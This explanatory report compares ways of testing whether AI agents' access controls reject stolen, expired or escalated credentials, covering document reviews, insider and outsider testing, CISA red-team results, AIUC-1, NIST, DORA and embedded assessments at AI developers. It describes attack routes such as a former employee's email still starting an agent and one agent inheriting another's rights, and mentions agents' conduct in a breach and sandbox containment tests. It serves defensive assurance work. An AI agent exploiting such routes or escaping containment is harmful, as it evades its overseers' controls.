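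Testers can use a simpler version of this now. On the day of the test, they record the same details, plus the access layer's settings and each service account's rights. The company then compares this record with the live system every week, leaving out memory because it changes too often. A fixed expiry date is still sensible, because the comparison will miss anything that nobody thought to record, such as a forgotten email address that starts an agent.

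## How does it differ from a document review or an internal test?

Maya's company could have looked for the same faults more cheaply. Its own security staff could have read the access rules and settings, or made the sixty attempts. The company could also have paid an outside firm to read the documents without making any of the attempts.

In an independent test, outsiders attempt requests that the access controls should block. A document review relies on documents instead of attempts, and an internal test is run by insiders. People often confuse these two differences. An outside auditor can spend a month at a company without trying one forbidden request, while NVIDIA's red team attacks its own employer's agents. A customer who hears that a supplier has passed an "independent security assessment" therefore can't tell from that description whether the assessors tried any forbidden requests.

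Both questions matter most to the company's directors, customers and insurers. The company's engineers can inspect a control whenever they like, but these groups need assurance, which is justified confidence that a control works, given to someone who cannot check.

### Examining, interviewing and testing

Assessors can examine, interview or test, according to the *assessment method* entry in NIST's security glossary. The three methods are part of SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to assessing security and privacy controls (NIST, 2022).

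NIST defines *examine* as checking, inspecting, reviewing, observing, studying or analysing something to understand it or obtain evidence. To examine the rule that only finance managers may start the payments agent, an assessor would read the policy, the agent's settings and perhaps its code. IT Law Wiki reproduces a definition from Scarfone and colleagues of interviewing as talking to people to understand or clarify something, or to find out where the evidence is. The assessor might ask the engineer who connected the expenses agent to the payments agent what information passes between them. NIST defines *test* as exercising something under specified conditions to compare its actual and expected behaviour. The clerk's £40 request was a test in this sense.

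Under NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, assessors determine whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. An assessor can learn a lot about the implementation from settings and code, but someone has to observe a control handling a request to know that it operates as intended.

Examination can include some of that, because NIST's *Review Techniques* cover logs as well as documents, rules and system settings. A log records what the software did, but only for requests that somebody made. If no clerk had ever asked the expenses agent for an immediate payment, the payments agent's log would show no sign of a problem.

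None of this settles who should do the work. NIST describes the guide's procedures as suitable for self-assessments and for independent third-party assessments.

In its catalogue of controls, NIST asks independent assessors to be impartial. They should not assess their own work, act as managers or employees of the organisation they serve, or become its advocates. Yet NIST also accepts independent assessors from within an organisation. An internal audit department that reports to the board might qualify, but the developers of the helpdesk agent would not.

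A stricter definition of independence is more useful for credential-abuse tests. An independent test is run by an outside party that chooses its own methods and controls its own findings. An outside firm's test is not independent in this sense if the firm follows the client's script and lets the client edit its report.

### Four combinations

| Who does what | Can detect | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
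| Insiders read documents | Missing or contradictory rules, accounts with too many rights, agents that nobody owns | Rules that the software doesn't enforce, and mistakes the reviewers made themselves when they wrote the rules |
| Outsiders read documents | The same faults, plus assumptions that staff no longer notice | Rules that the software doesn't enforce, and anything the company leaves out of the documents |
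| Insiders make attempts | Rules that the software doesn't enforce, soon after the fault appears if they test often | Entry points and attacks that staff haven't thought of, and bad rules that the software enforces |
| Outsiders make attempts | Rules that the software doesn't enforce, forgotten entry points, and whether staff notice an intruder | Anything outside the agreed scope or the time available, and bad rules that the software enforces |

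The written rule about the payments agent was correct, so a reviewer who read only the rules would have approved it. A reviewer who also read the settings might have noticed that the payments agent accepted every request from the expenses agent's service account, and asked why. The problem with the former employee's email would have been harder to find by reading documents, because the procedure for leavers and the settings of the email trigger could each look sensible to someone who never sent an email from a closed account.

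The directors would not have learned from any document that staff noticed only 13 of the 20 attempts that should have raised an alarm. The company might have promised in writing to cancel tokens within 60 minutes, but the 52-minute figure came from a measurement.

A review can also find faults that testers would count as successes. Suppose the company's table lets a finance manager approve and pay a claim without a second person. The testers confirm that the manager can do both, as the table permits, and record a pass. A reviewer is more likely to ask whether one person should have that power. KedgeFlow's gateway had the same limit when it correctly enforced a policy that allowed a harmful action.

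### What each could have found at ServiceNow

An outsider making attempts found the ServiceNow flaw. Whether anyone else could have found it is a matter of reasoning, not record.

ServiceNow's own staff were best placed to see from the code that every customer received the same secret and that an email address was enough to link an account. They might still have overlooked both weaknesses, which would have done much less damage in the older chatbot alone, and someone reviewing the new AI agents might never have opened the chatbot's design. NIST warns about this pattern, noting that organisations often add controls one at a time and that the results can be inconsistent.

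Outsiders reviewing documents would have depended on what ServiceNow gave them. They would have found the design of the dedicated interface for outside agents reassuring, because it required callers to have an account. With all the code and plenty of time, they could have traced the other route to the agents, which ran from the chatbot to the workflow that started them.

Internal testers could have tried the chatbot route at any time, but they would have done so only if it was on their list of things to try. A tester who shared the general belief that undeployed agents couldn't run outside testing had little reason to try running one.

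A hired outside team might also have missed the flaw if its contract covered only the dedicated interface. A team working for a single customer could have shown that the email matching was too weak, but might not have realised that every other customer had the same secret. Costello had no client to limit his scope. His discovery is therefore good evidence for the value of testing by outsiders who choose their own targets, but weaker evidence for the value of outside testing in general.

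It is also only one case, and published cases make outside testers look better at finding flaws than they are. When a company's own staff find a flaw like this before release, they fix it and nobody else hears of it.

### Why outside attempts set a higher bar

An organisation with a faulty access layer should find it harder to pass an independent test than a document review or an internal test, partly because the testers try to gain access with stolen or escalated credentials and partly because they come from outside the organisation.

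A document review shows only that someone wrote a rule down, so testers have to try to break the rule to find out whether the software enforces it. Even an honest description of METR's dashboard would have included the Google sign-in, which a fault in the code had disabled. NIST considers penetration testing especially important when an organisation moves to newer technology, and agents are a good example. Few organisations have had time to learn where their agents' behaviour differs from their written rules.

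This part of the argument applies equally to internal testers. The case for outsiders rests on assumptions and incentives.

The people who built a control tend to test the cases they had in mind while building it. The developers at Maya's company were thinking of the chat window when they wrote the rule about finance managers, so they would probably have tested the chat window. Outsiders don't know which routes are supposed to be impossible, so they try them. But outsiders have habits too, and even an independent firm will never try an expired token if it attacks every client's agents by typing prompts.

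Insiders may also have reasons to soften what they find. An employee who reports that clerks can get unapproved claims paid may embarrass a colleague or delay a launch, and whoever decides how to respond may have approved the design. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. This problem remains even if a company's staff are entirely honest with one another, because the company still chooses what to tell everyone else. Google, for example, publicly confirmed Gemini's break-ins only after a newspaper reported them.

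### What CISA's testers found

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, runs red-team assessments of other organisations and publishes some of the results. The tests cover ordinary networks rather than AI agents, but they are among the better public evidence of what outsiders find when they try to break in.

CISA's testers imitate real attackers to find out how well an organisation detects and responds to them. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes one such assessment, which a critical infrastructure organisation had requested. Another type, called SILENTSHIELD, starts without notice. The testers act like a foreign state's hackers for a long period and measure how long such hackers could stay on the network. Afterwards they work directly with the organisation's defenders, so the exercise also serves as training. CISA ran a SILENTSHIELD assessment at a federal agency in early 2023.

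The most informative results came out in August 2026, when CISA published two assessments it had run at the same time, one of an organisation in the government services sector and the other of a water utility. Both organisations had asked for the assessments (Bennet, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, 2026). The testers used nearly identical methods at both (WaterISAC, *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*, 2026).

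At the government organisation, the testers broke into several workstations, raised their privileges across the whole network and moved on to other systems. The security staff never flagged them. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that the staff had received alerts but failed to act on them. In one example from IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*, staff closed a genuine alert as a false alarm because nobody could work out who owned the server.

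The water utility's staff caught the harmful programs from the testers' phishing emails as they started to run, and isolated each affected workstation within about 20 minutes. CISA then switched to an assumed-breach test and gave its testers a foothold inside the network. The staff intercepted some of what followed but did not stop the testers. At both organisations, the testers took full control of the network's accounts and reached sensitive business systems, according to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026).

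Starks's headline describes detection and Paganini's describes access, so the two don't contradict each other. If CISA had stopped when the utility blocked the phishing emails, it would have learned nothing about the controls further inside the utility's network. An organisation testing its agents has the same reason to give the testers a credential at the start.

A document review might well have rated the two organisations alike, and a list of security products would not have included the server that nobody could identify. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told IT Pro that the gap between the two "had nothing to do with tools or maturity", since both faced comparable attacks and triggered similar alerts.

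In an earlier case, CISA (2023) reported on an assessment of a large infrastructure organisation that it described as having a mature cyber posture. The testers moved between several sites undetected, even when they tried to provoke a response, according to the summary in the *Cybersecurity Advisory* (2023) circulated by the American Hospital Association (AHA). Prompts for a second login step did keep them out of one sensitive system. They had a workable plan for reaching another but ran out of time.

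These results show that competent outsiders find serious faults in organisations that take security seriously. They don't show how many of those faults a cheaper document review or internal test would have found, because the published results include neither for the same networks. Organisations that ask for an assessment may also differ from those that don't, and CISA may publish the cases with the clearest lessons.

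### What insiders do better

Employees know the company's systems and are there all year. One may remember an email address that still triggers an agent, while an outside tester has to find it. The company can reduce the outsiders' disadvantage by giving them its inventory, settings and code. NIST describes a standard penetration test as starting with an analysis based on full knowledge of the system. Withholding this information makes sense if the aim is to learn how far an attacker without it would get, but it wastes time if the aim is to test whether the controls work.

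Frequency is a harder problem, because most companies wouldn't pay for outside testers to visit every week. If a fault is equally likely to appear on any day of the year, an annual outside test will leave it undetected for about six months on average, whereas staff who run the same attempts every week will find it in three or four days. But the testers can leave their attempts behind as automated checks for the staff to run, and return each year to look for whatever those checks don't cover.

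Even an annual visit may be too expensive for some organisations. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI reports that critics of a decision to reduce infrastructure operators' access to hands-on assessments fear smaller operators will struggle to find comparable help they can afford. When a small organisation's own staff have to do the assessing, NIST suggests that independent experts review the results for completeness and accuracy. The experts could notice that nobody tried the email route, but they would have to trust that the recorded refusals happened.

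### Who pays and who sets the scope

The client usually decides what outside testers may test and whether to hire them again. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser notes that the vendor of an AI agent chooses which agent to certify and which accredited auditor to use. Because auditors compete for repeat business, a firm may attract clients by promising to be quick and easy. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

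The company behind AIUC-1 also sells insurance for the agents it certifies. Its founders argue that this keeps it honest, because it would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. The incentive is real, but its strength depends on how much cover the company sells and how soon losses occur. An insurer would pay nothing for a fault that outsiders exploit without being noticed, or for one that harms people who never make a claim.

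Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between the industry and its auditors. They also want new ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. NIST considers the system owner's role in contracting when judging an assessor's independence. At Maya's company, the directors would therefore hire the testers and receive the report directly, and the head of IT could not shorten it. The testers should also be able to add any agent they discover during the work to the test. If the company refuses, the report should name the agent and record the refusal.

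The company pays its outside testers, which is a good reason to distrust some outside tests but not a reason to prefer internal ones. The company also pays its own staff, who depend on it more than testers with other clients do.

### What a test leaves out

A reviewer can read the whole design, while testers can make only a limited number of attempts. NIST acknowledges that penetration testers have limited time, resources and skill. In the assessment that CISA published in 2023, the testers failed to reach the second sensitive system only because they ran out of time, so the result was not evidence that the system was secure. Reviews are also better at finding weak policies and settings that testers' attempts miss.

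In practice, reviewers also sample. An assessor with a week at a company that runs fifty agents won't read every settings file or interview every engineer. Even an assessor who read the entire design wouldn't know from it whether the live system matches.

The two methods are most useful together. If a review of the code shows that all requests from former employees pass through the same check, and several attempts show that the check works, the company has good grounds to trust it for requests the testers didn't try. Testers can also use a review to decide where to look. The odd setting on the payments agent would have been an obvious place to start.

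### A pass that makes things worse

If outsiders test three agents on one day in October and find nothing, that doesn't show that the agents are safe or justify relaxing precautions. But the effort that went into the test can make the result more persuasive than it should be. Customers may read "passed" as "safe", and directors may postpone repairs, give the agents wider rights or stop funding the monitoring.

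A test can create a weakness. WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes the assessment that CISA published in 2024, in which CISA's testers got into the organisation through a web shell, a program that lets someone control a web server remotely. Another security firm had left the web shell there after an earlier assessment.

Any assessment can give false confidence, and a reassuring document review has less evidence behind it than a test does. The remedy is to report the test's limits alongside its result and to check that the clean-up worked.

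### When an internal test is better

An independent test is more demanding than a document review or an internal test if the testers choose how they try to get past the controls, have enough time and information to do so, can see the logs, and report to someone who doesn't run the agents. The advantage shrinks if any of these conditions is missing.

Suppose one company hires an outside firm for two days. The firm may use only the chat window, which covers 10 of the 48 forbidden combinations. It has no access to logs and lets the client approve the report. A second company's own staff try all 60 combinations every week, check the records at each target system and report to the board. The internal test is better at finding faults. The outside firm could not find a fault in the email route, for example.

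The second company's customers still have to trust that its staff made the attempts and reported them accurately. An outside team could help by repeating ten of the 60 attempts, chosen at random. If a quarter of the 60 results were wrong, all ten repeats would match the company's records only about 4% of the time. If three results were wrong, all ten would match about 57% of the time. A day of checking can therefore rule out widespread misreporting, but it can't rule out that the company hid one embarrassing fault. These figures assume that the team picks the ten itself and that nothing has changed since the company's own test.

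For most organisations, a sensible order is to review the documents first, then have staff attempt access with stolen or escalated credentials and fix what they find, and then bring in outside testers. That way, the organisation doesn't pay expensive testers to find faults that its own staff could have found quickly. But an organisation that suspects its staff of hiding something should bring in the outsiders first.

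### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale for how much confidence an outside audit can justify. They wrote it for developers of frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones.

| Level | Practicality in January 2026 | Basis for the auditors' conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI in general | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly concerns particular systems |
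| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of the whole company |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Fewer assumptions, with checks across the company's systems, processes and risks |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company |

Suppose an AI developer shows its auditors a well-protected helpdesk agent and doesn't mention a second agent that anyone on its network can start. At AAL-1, the auditors could find a fault in the agent they were shown, but would probably never learn of the second. At AAL-2, they would have a better chance of finding it because they could compare the company's statements with its internal records. They still couldn't rule out that the company had deliberately kept it out of those records. This example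 is an inference from the general description of the levels.

A level measures confidence in the audit's conclusions, not the company's safety, so an AAL-2 audit could conclude, with good evidence, that a developer's access controls are poor.

One credential-abuse test doesn't qualify a company for any of these levels. The audits Brundage and colleagues describe cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, breaches of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They also cover the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions about safety. A credential-abuse test contributes mostly to the information security part. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company by one component tested in isolation. A developer that advertised an AAL based on such a test would encourage its customers to make that mistake.

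Some of the proposal's many contributors have an interest in its adoption. They include staff of organisations that assess AI systems and of the AI Underwriting Company, which issues the AIUC-1 certificates. That doesn't make the scale wrong, and several of the proposal's recommendations would restrict auditors as well as developers. The scale's usefulness will depend on whether auditors report a low level when their access allows nothing higher.

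## Who requires or offers such testing today?

No major certificate, standard or law explicitly requires outside testers to try starting AI agents with stolen or escalated credentials. Several would allow such a test, and the EU's rules for financial firms could lead to one if an agent supports an important service.

A customer can ask whether a scheme covers AI agents, whether it requires testers to try to get past the access controls or accepts documents alone, whether the testers must be independent, and whether it specifically mentions credential abuse. The guide by the Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP's AI Exchange includes spoofed credentials, but following it is voluntary.

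### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC-1 is the scheme that focuses most directly on agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 and updates it regularly. The 15 July 2026 release accompanies AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally.

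Five of its requirements bear most closely on who can start an agent and what the agent can then do.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Does it ask for attempts? |
|---|---|---|
| B001, adversarial testing | Tests at least every quarter, with examples such as prompt injection and simulated malicious tool calls | Yes, with hostile inputs |
| B004, protection of endpoints | Limits on probing and copying through the agent's external connections | Yes, with simulated outside attacks such as high-volume requests |
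| B007, user access | Access by role, restricted administrator rights and a review every quarter | No |
| B008, deployment environment | Checks on who is calling, at programming interfaces and between agents | No |
| D004, tool calls | Outside experts test, at least every three months, whether the agent takes unauthorised actions or reads restricted information | Yes, aimed at the agent's tools |

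B007 and B008 describe the controls that a credential-abuse test would attack, and B008 gives checking tokens and their scope as an example. But neither requires anyone to present a bad token and check whether it is rejected. At Maya's company, a quarterly access review could confirm that the former employee was no longer on any list of users, even though an email from his old account still started the helpdesk agent.

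D004 comes closest to filling this gap, but it doesn't specify whose identity the tester should use. AIUC's example is an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund, and an independent tester attempts actions outside the agent's intended scope. A test like this could well find the unapproved £40 claim if the tester signed in as a clerk. If she signed in as a finance manager, the payments agent would be right to accept her request, and she wouldn't learn whether it would accept the same request from a clerk.

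AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board has a similar gap. It recommends that agent systems prevent or detect privilege escalation and unsafe delegation, but neither appears by name in its list of what tests should cover. The list includes unauthorised tool use and interactions between agents, so a thorough tester might still check for some of the same problems.

*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm authorised to assess companies against the standard, lists hallucinations, prompt injections, data leakage, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs among the risks tested. Schellman presents these as examples, so AIUC's testers may also try stolen credentials, but customers should ask whether they do.

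Two of the most relevant protections are optional in AIUC-1, which lists them as things a company "may" do rather than "should" do. One would stop an agent from silently inheriting greater rights from the agent that called it, which is close to what went wrong between the expenses and payments agents. The other would raise an alert when somebody uses a credential outside its approved scope.

### Who makes the attempts for AIUC-1

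Outside auditors examine the company's controls, but AIUC itself runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. According to Schellman, AIUC's team first looks for gaps and helps the company close them, then attacks the system. The auditor then carries out the full audit. Most companies take four to eight weeks.

Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant. That is a real safeguard, but only for its part of the work, which is evaluating evidence. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says that the audit by BSI, another certification firm, covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC itself makes the attempts to get past the access controls, and it has already advised the company on its weaknesses.

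AIUC's tests have an advantage over internal ones because AIUC is outside the companies it certifies. But it is less independent than "third-party" suggests, because it also helps clients prepare and so has some reason to find their preparation adequate. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* adds that AIUC accredits the auditors too, whereas certification under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI across an organisation, works through accredited certification bodies. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence", which applies equally to its own scheme.

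Zeltser also writes that a company can satisfy some of the controls that depend on judgement in the standard's safety and society domains with documents alone. The standard's wording supports him on society, where both requirements let a company "implement or document" its guardrails against misuse. His criticism is only partly fair on safety, where three requirements call for outside testing at least every three months.

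He doesn't make this criticism of the access controls, which belong to the security domain. B007 and B008 require companies to put controls in place, not just describe them. But neither requires an attempt to get past the controls, so an auditor could probably judge both from policies, settings and lists of users. These controls could therefore also exist only on paper.

AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. Zeltser advises customers to ask for the latest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Quarterly tests are well suited to checking decisions that a language model makes. They are less useful for checking access if testers send the same hostile prompts each time, because the testers could miss a new email address that starts an agent. AIUC recommends that financial firms also reassess an agent when its identities, credentials or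 permissions change. This would catch more access faults than testing only on a fixed schedule.

A company can include a credential-abuse test in its testing under the current AIUC-1 standard. B001 allows it to combine its agent tests with a broader penetration test, and the testers could include expired, borrowed and low-privilege credentials. The company should then show customers the actual test results, because AIUC distinguishes certification, which shows conformity with specified criteria, from assurance, which concerns whether a particular system's controls work where it is deployed.

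### NIST's controls and its work on agent identity

Control CA-8 in NIST's catalogue of security controls requires penetration testing. US federal agencies have to use the catalogue, and many other organisations choose to. Under CA-8, each organisation decides how often to test and which systems to include.

NIST's baselines, which are its standard selections of controls, include CA-8 only for high-impact systems, where a failure could do severe or catastrophic harm. The high-impact baseline also requires an independent tester, who may come from inside the organisation. No baseline includes the CA-8 enhancement for red-team exercises.

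An agency could therefore run a helpdesk agent on a moderate-impact system without CA-8 applying, unless the agency or another rule added it. Even on a high-impact system, the agency might test the network and leave out the agents. CA-8 doesn't mention agents or stolen credentials, but penetration testers commonly use stolen credentials anyway, so a contract that put the agents in scope would cover much of what a credential-abuse test does.

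NIST has also proposed overlays for AI, which adapt its control catalogue to one kind of system by adding controls, removing them or filling in their blanks. Its August 2025 plan had five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents that work together. An agent overlay could fill in CA-8's blanks by naming the agent access layer as a system to test and setting how often to test it. It could also specify attempts with expired tokens or tokens meant for other systems. The plan did not go into that detail.

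Booth and colleagues published NIST's concept paper on agent identity as a draft on 5 February 2026. It comes from a different part of the agency, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which works with technology companies to build examples of secure systems. The centre uses concept papers to seek comments on possible projects, and they create no requirements.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November 2026. These responses have shaped a planned project to demonstrate how systems can identify, authenticate and authorise AI agents.

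No settled standard yet covers how an agent should show whom it is acting for. A NIST demonstration would give companies a working example to copy and testers a reference for comparison. But a company can copy a sound design and misconfigure it, so its own agents would still need testing.

### Financial firms in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It has the strongest testing rules of the laws discussed here. Most firms must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year, using testers who are independent but may be employees. These routine tests can take many forms, including code reviews, so a firm can meet the annual requirement without staging a full attack.

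Firms that regulators select for their importance must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. The testers study which attackers are likely to target the firm and then imitate their methods on its live systems. Detailed rules adopted in 2025 require the active attack to last at least 12 weeks. Only a small group at the firm knows about the test.

Outside testers are compulsory in two situations:

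- Banks that count as significant under the EU's banking supervision rules, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use them.
- Other selected firms may use their own staff if the regulator approves, but must bring in outsiders for every third test.

A firm that is tested every three years and uses its own staff as often as possible would use outside testers only once every nine years. Even when its own staff run the test, an outside company must supply the information about likely attackers, so the firm's staff don't have sole control over which threats the test covers.

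DORA's testing rules don't mention AI agents, but they cover any technology that supports a critical or important function. An agent that an insurer uses to pay claims could therefore fall within a threat-led test. An agent used only to book meeting rooms probably would not, even though an attacker might use it to reach something more important.

The rules also don't require testers to try a fixed set of bad credentials. Threat-led testing follows the routes a likely attacker would take, and attackers often use stolen credentials. The detailed rules let the firm help testers who get stuck, for example by giving them access they couldn't gain in the time available, which resembles an assumed-breach test.

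The two approaches still produce different evidence. A threat-led team that finds one way to the payments system may follow it and leave dozens of other combinations untried. Its report can show that a capable attacker would succeed, but the insurer can't learn from it which of its 48 forbidden combinations work. An insurer could use both, testing the agents systematically first and then running the threat-led test to find what the list left out.

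Outside the EU, the Financial Stability Board's draft practices for AI in finance may encourage similar testing. According to AIUC, the June 2026 draft covers agents' identity and access, limits on their rights, and red-teaming, and calls for testing to remain separate from development. The practices are options for firms to consider. AIUC wants the final version to explain what evidence a firm should have before it relies on a high-risk agent.

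### Laws for AI developers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and Illinois's SB 315 apply to companies that develop advanced AI models. Maya's company only runs agents, so neither would apply to it.

The EU published the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with its AI Act. The chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most capable models. Its security measures are meant to prevent unauthorised access to those models and theft of their parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. The recommended measures include red-teaming and outside security reviews, although a developer may substitute others that achieve the same objectives.

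This covers a different risk from the misuse of a helpdesk agent, since someone who can start the agent doesn't need to steal the model behind it. The two risks overlap inside an AI developer if an internal coding agent can reach the parameters of an unreleased model, because anyone who can start that agent may be able to reach them too. A developer that took the code's aim seriously would include its internal agents in its red-teaming, but the code doesn't specify a test of who can start them.

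The code also requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" carry out model evaluations (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). A model evaluation measures what a model can do and how it tends to behave. An evaluator could complete one with a valid credential without learning whether the developer would have rejected an invalid one.

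Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks and the measures against them. From 2028, developers must also hire a third party each year to independently audit whether they comply.

As Charnock and colleagues quote it, the audit clause concerns compliance with that section of the law and doesn't prescribe a method, so an auditor might rely on documents and interviews. The auditor would have a much more definite claim to check if the developer's framework stated that outsiders test its internal agents with stolen credentials every year than if it promised only "appropriate access controls."

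The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which leaves the same incentive to hire someone undemanding that Zeltser describes for AIUC-1.

### Embedded assessments at AI developers

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's. Evaluators usually work at the developer's offices, where they can examine internal systems, question staff and read documents. Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to an ongoing arrangement. The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

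METR had already tried the approach at Anthropic in March, in a short pilot that examined how the company monitors its internal agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face breach. They could not question the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. They were there to investigate the breach, not to test whether OpenAI's access controls would reject a bad credential.

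Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, recommend that embedded assessments also cover the security controls and permissions of developers' internal agents. They wrote in September that such assessments "have not yet been trialed, to our knowledge". The pledges are therefore for access to carry out a kind of test that nobody had publicly tried by then, at the companies whose agents can probably reach some of the most valuable systems.

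In the proposed assessment, evaluators would test whether barriers such as sandboxes, which isolate a program from other systems, contain an agent. They would also check whether each agent has only the tools, permissions and credentials its task requires, whether it can obtain more, and how staff approve any increase.

The proposed assessment overlaps with a credential-abuse test but does not replace it. The assessment treats the agent as the possible intruder and examines what it can reach. A credential-abuse test starts earlier, with a person, program or other agent that should not be able to start the agent being tested. An evaluator might find that a coding agent is well contained and has few rights, but that a former contractor's token can still start it. The overlap is greatest when one agent invokes another, because the calling agent is then both a possible intruder and the principal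 whose credential needs checking.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as the internal team responsible for a system, and to be able to attack its safeguards directly. With this access, evaluators could make a forbidden request and read the logs to see which control, if any, stopped it.

Working on site also avoids a security risk of remote testing. A developer may have to give remote evaluators credentials that work over the internet, and an attacker who broke into the evaluators' network could steal those credentials and use them to enter the developer's systems.

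Developers may hesitate to allow such testing because descriptions of sandboxes and access rules would be useful to an attacker, and evaluators may see trade secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, supervision and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. They note that banks and nuclear plants already accept inspectors on their premises.

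Cost is another objection. The investigation at OpenAI had been planned for two days on site, and its AI-assisted analysis used about $400,000 of model access, much of it to make sense of some 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages between agents. A test of access controls should be cheaper, because most attempts have an expected result and the evaluators only need to explain the exceptions.

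The tests' independence would depend on terms that the developers and evaluators still have to agree on. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would have the final say over the text, and the developer could remove only sensitive information. Under those terms, outsiders could place considerable trust in the results.

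They also mention an optional clause that would undermine that trust by letting a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. It might persuade a nervous developer to take part. But if developers could withdraw after seeing bad results, the published reports would give too favourable a picture, and customers couldn't tell how many evaluations had gone unpublished.

The table compares the schemes on the four points.

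| Scheme | Does it cover AI agents? | Does it demand attempts? | Must the tester be independent? | Does it name credential abuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Yes | Yes for hostile inputs and tool calls; no for user access and caller authentication | Partly; AIUC makes the attempts, but also helps clients prepare and issues the certificate | Not in its testing requirements |
| NIST's CA-8 | Only if the organisation includes them | Yes, at a frequency the organisation sets | Yes for high-impact systems, though the tester may be internal | No |
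| NIST's agent identity paper | Yes | No; it asks for comments | Not applicable | It sets no tests |
| NIST's overlays, as planned in August 2025 | Yes, in two of the five | Not specified in the plan | Not specified in the plan | Not specified in the plan |
| DORA's threat-led tests | Not by name, but an agent behind a critical or important function can be in scope | Yes, on live systems | Outside testers always for significant banks, and at least every third test for other selected firms | No, but testers imitate attackers who may use stolen credentials |
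| EU Code of Practice | Not specifically; it covers developers' most capable models | Recommends red-teaming | Outside evaluators for model evaluations; outside security reviews are a recommended measure | No test of who can invoke an agent |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not specifically; it covers large frontier developers | The audit clause sets no method | Yes, a third party that the developer hires | Not in the audit clause |
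| Embedded assessments, as Charnock and colleagues propose them | Yes, developers' internal agents | Yes | Yes, with control over the published findings | Partly; they cover agents that gain excessive credentials or rights |
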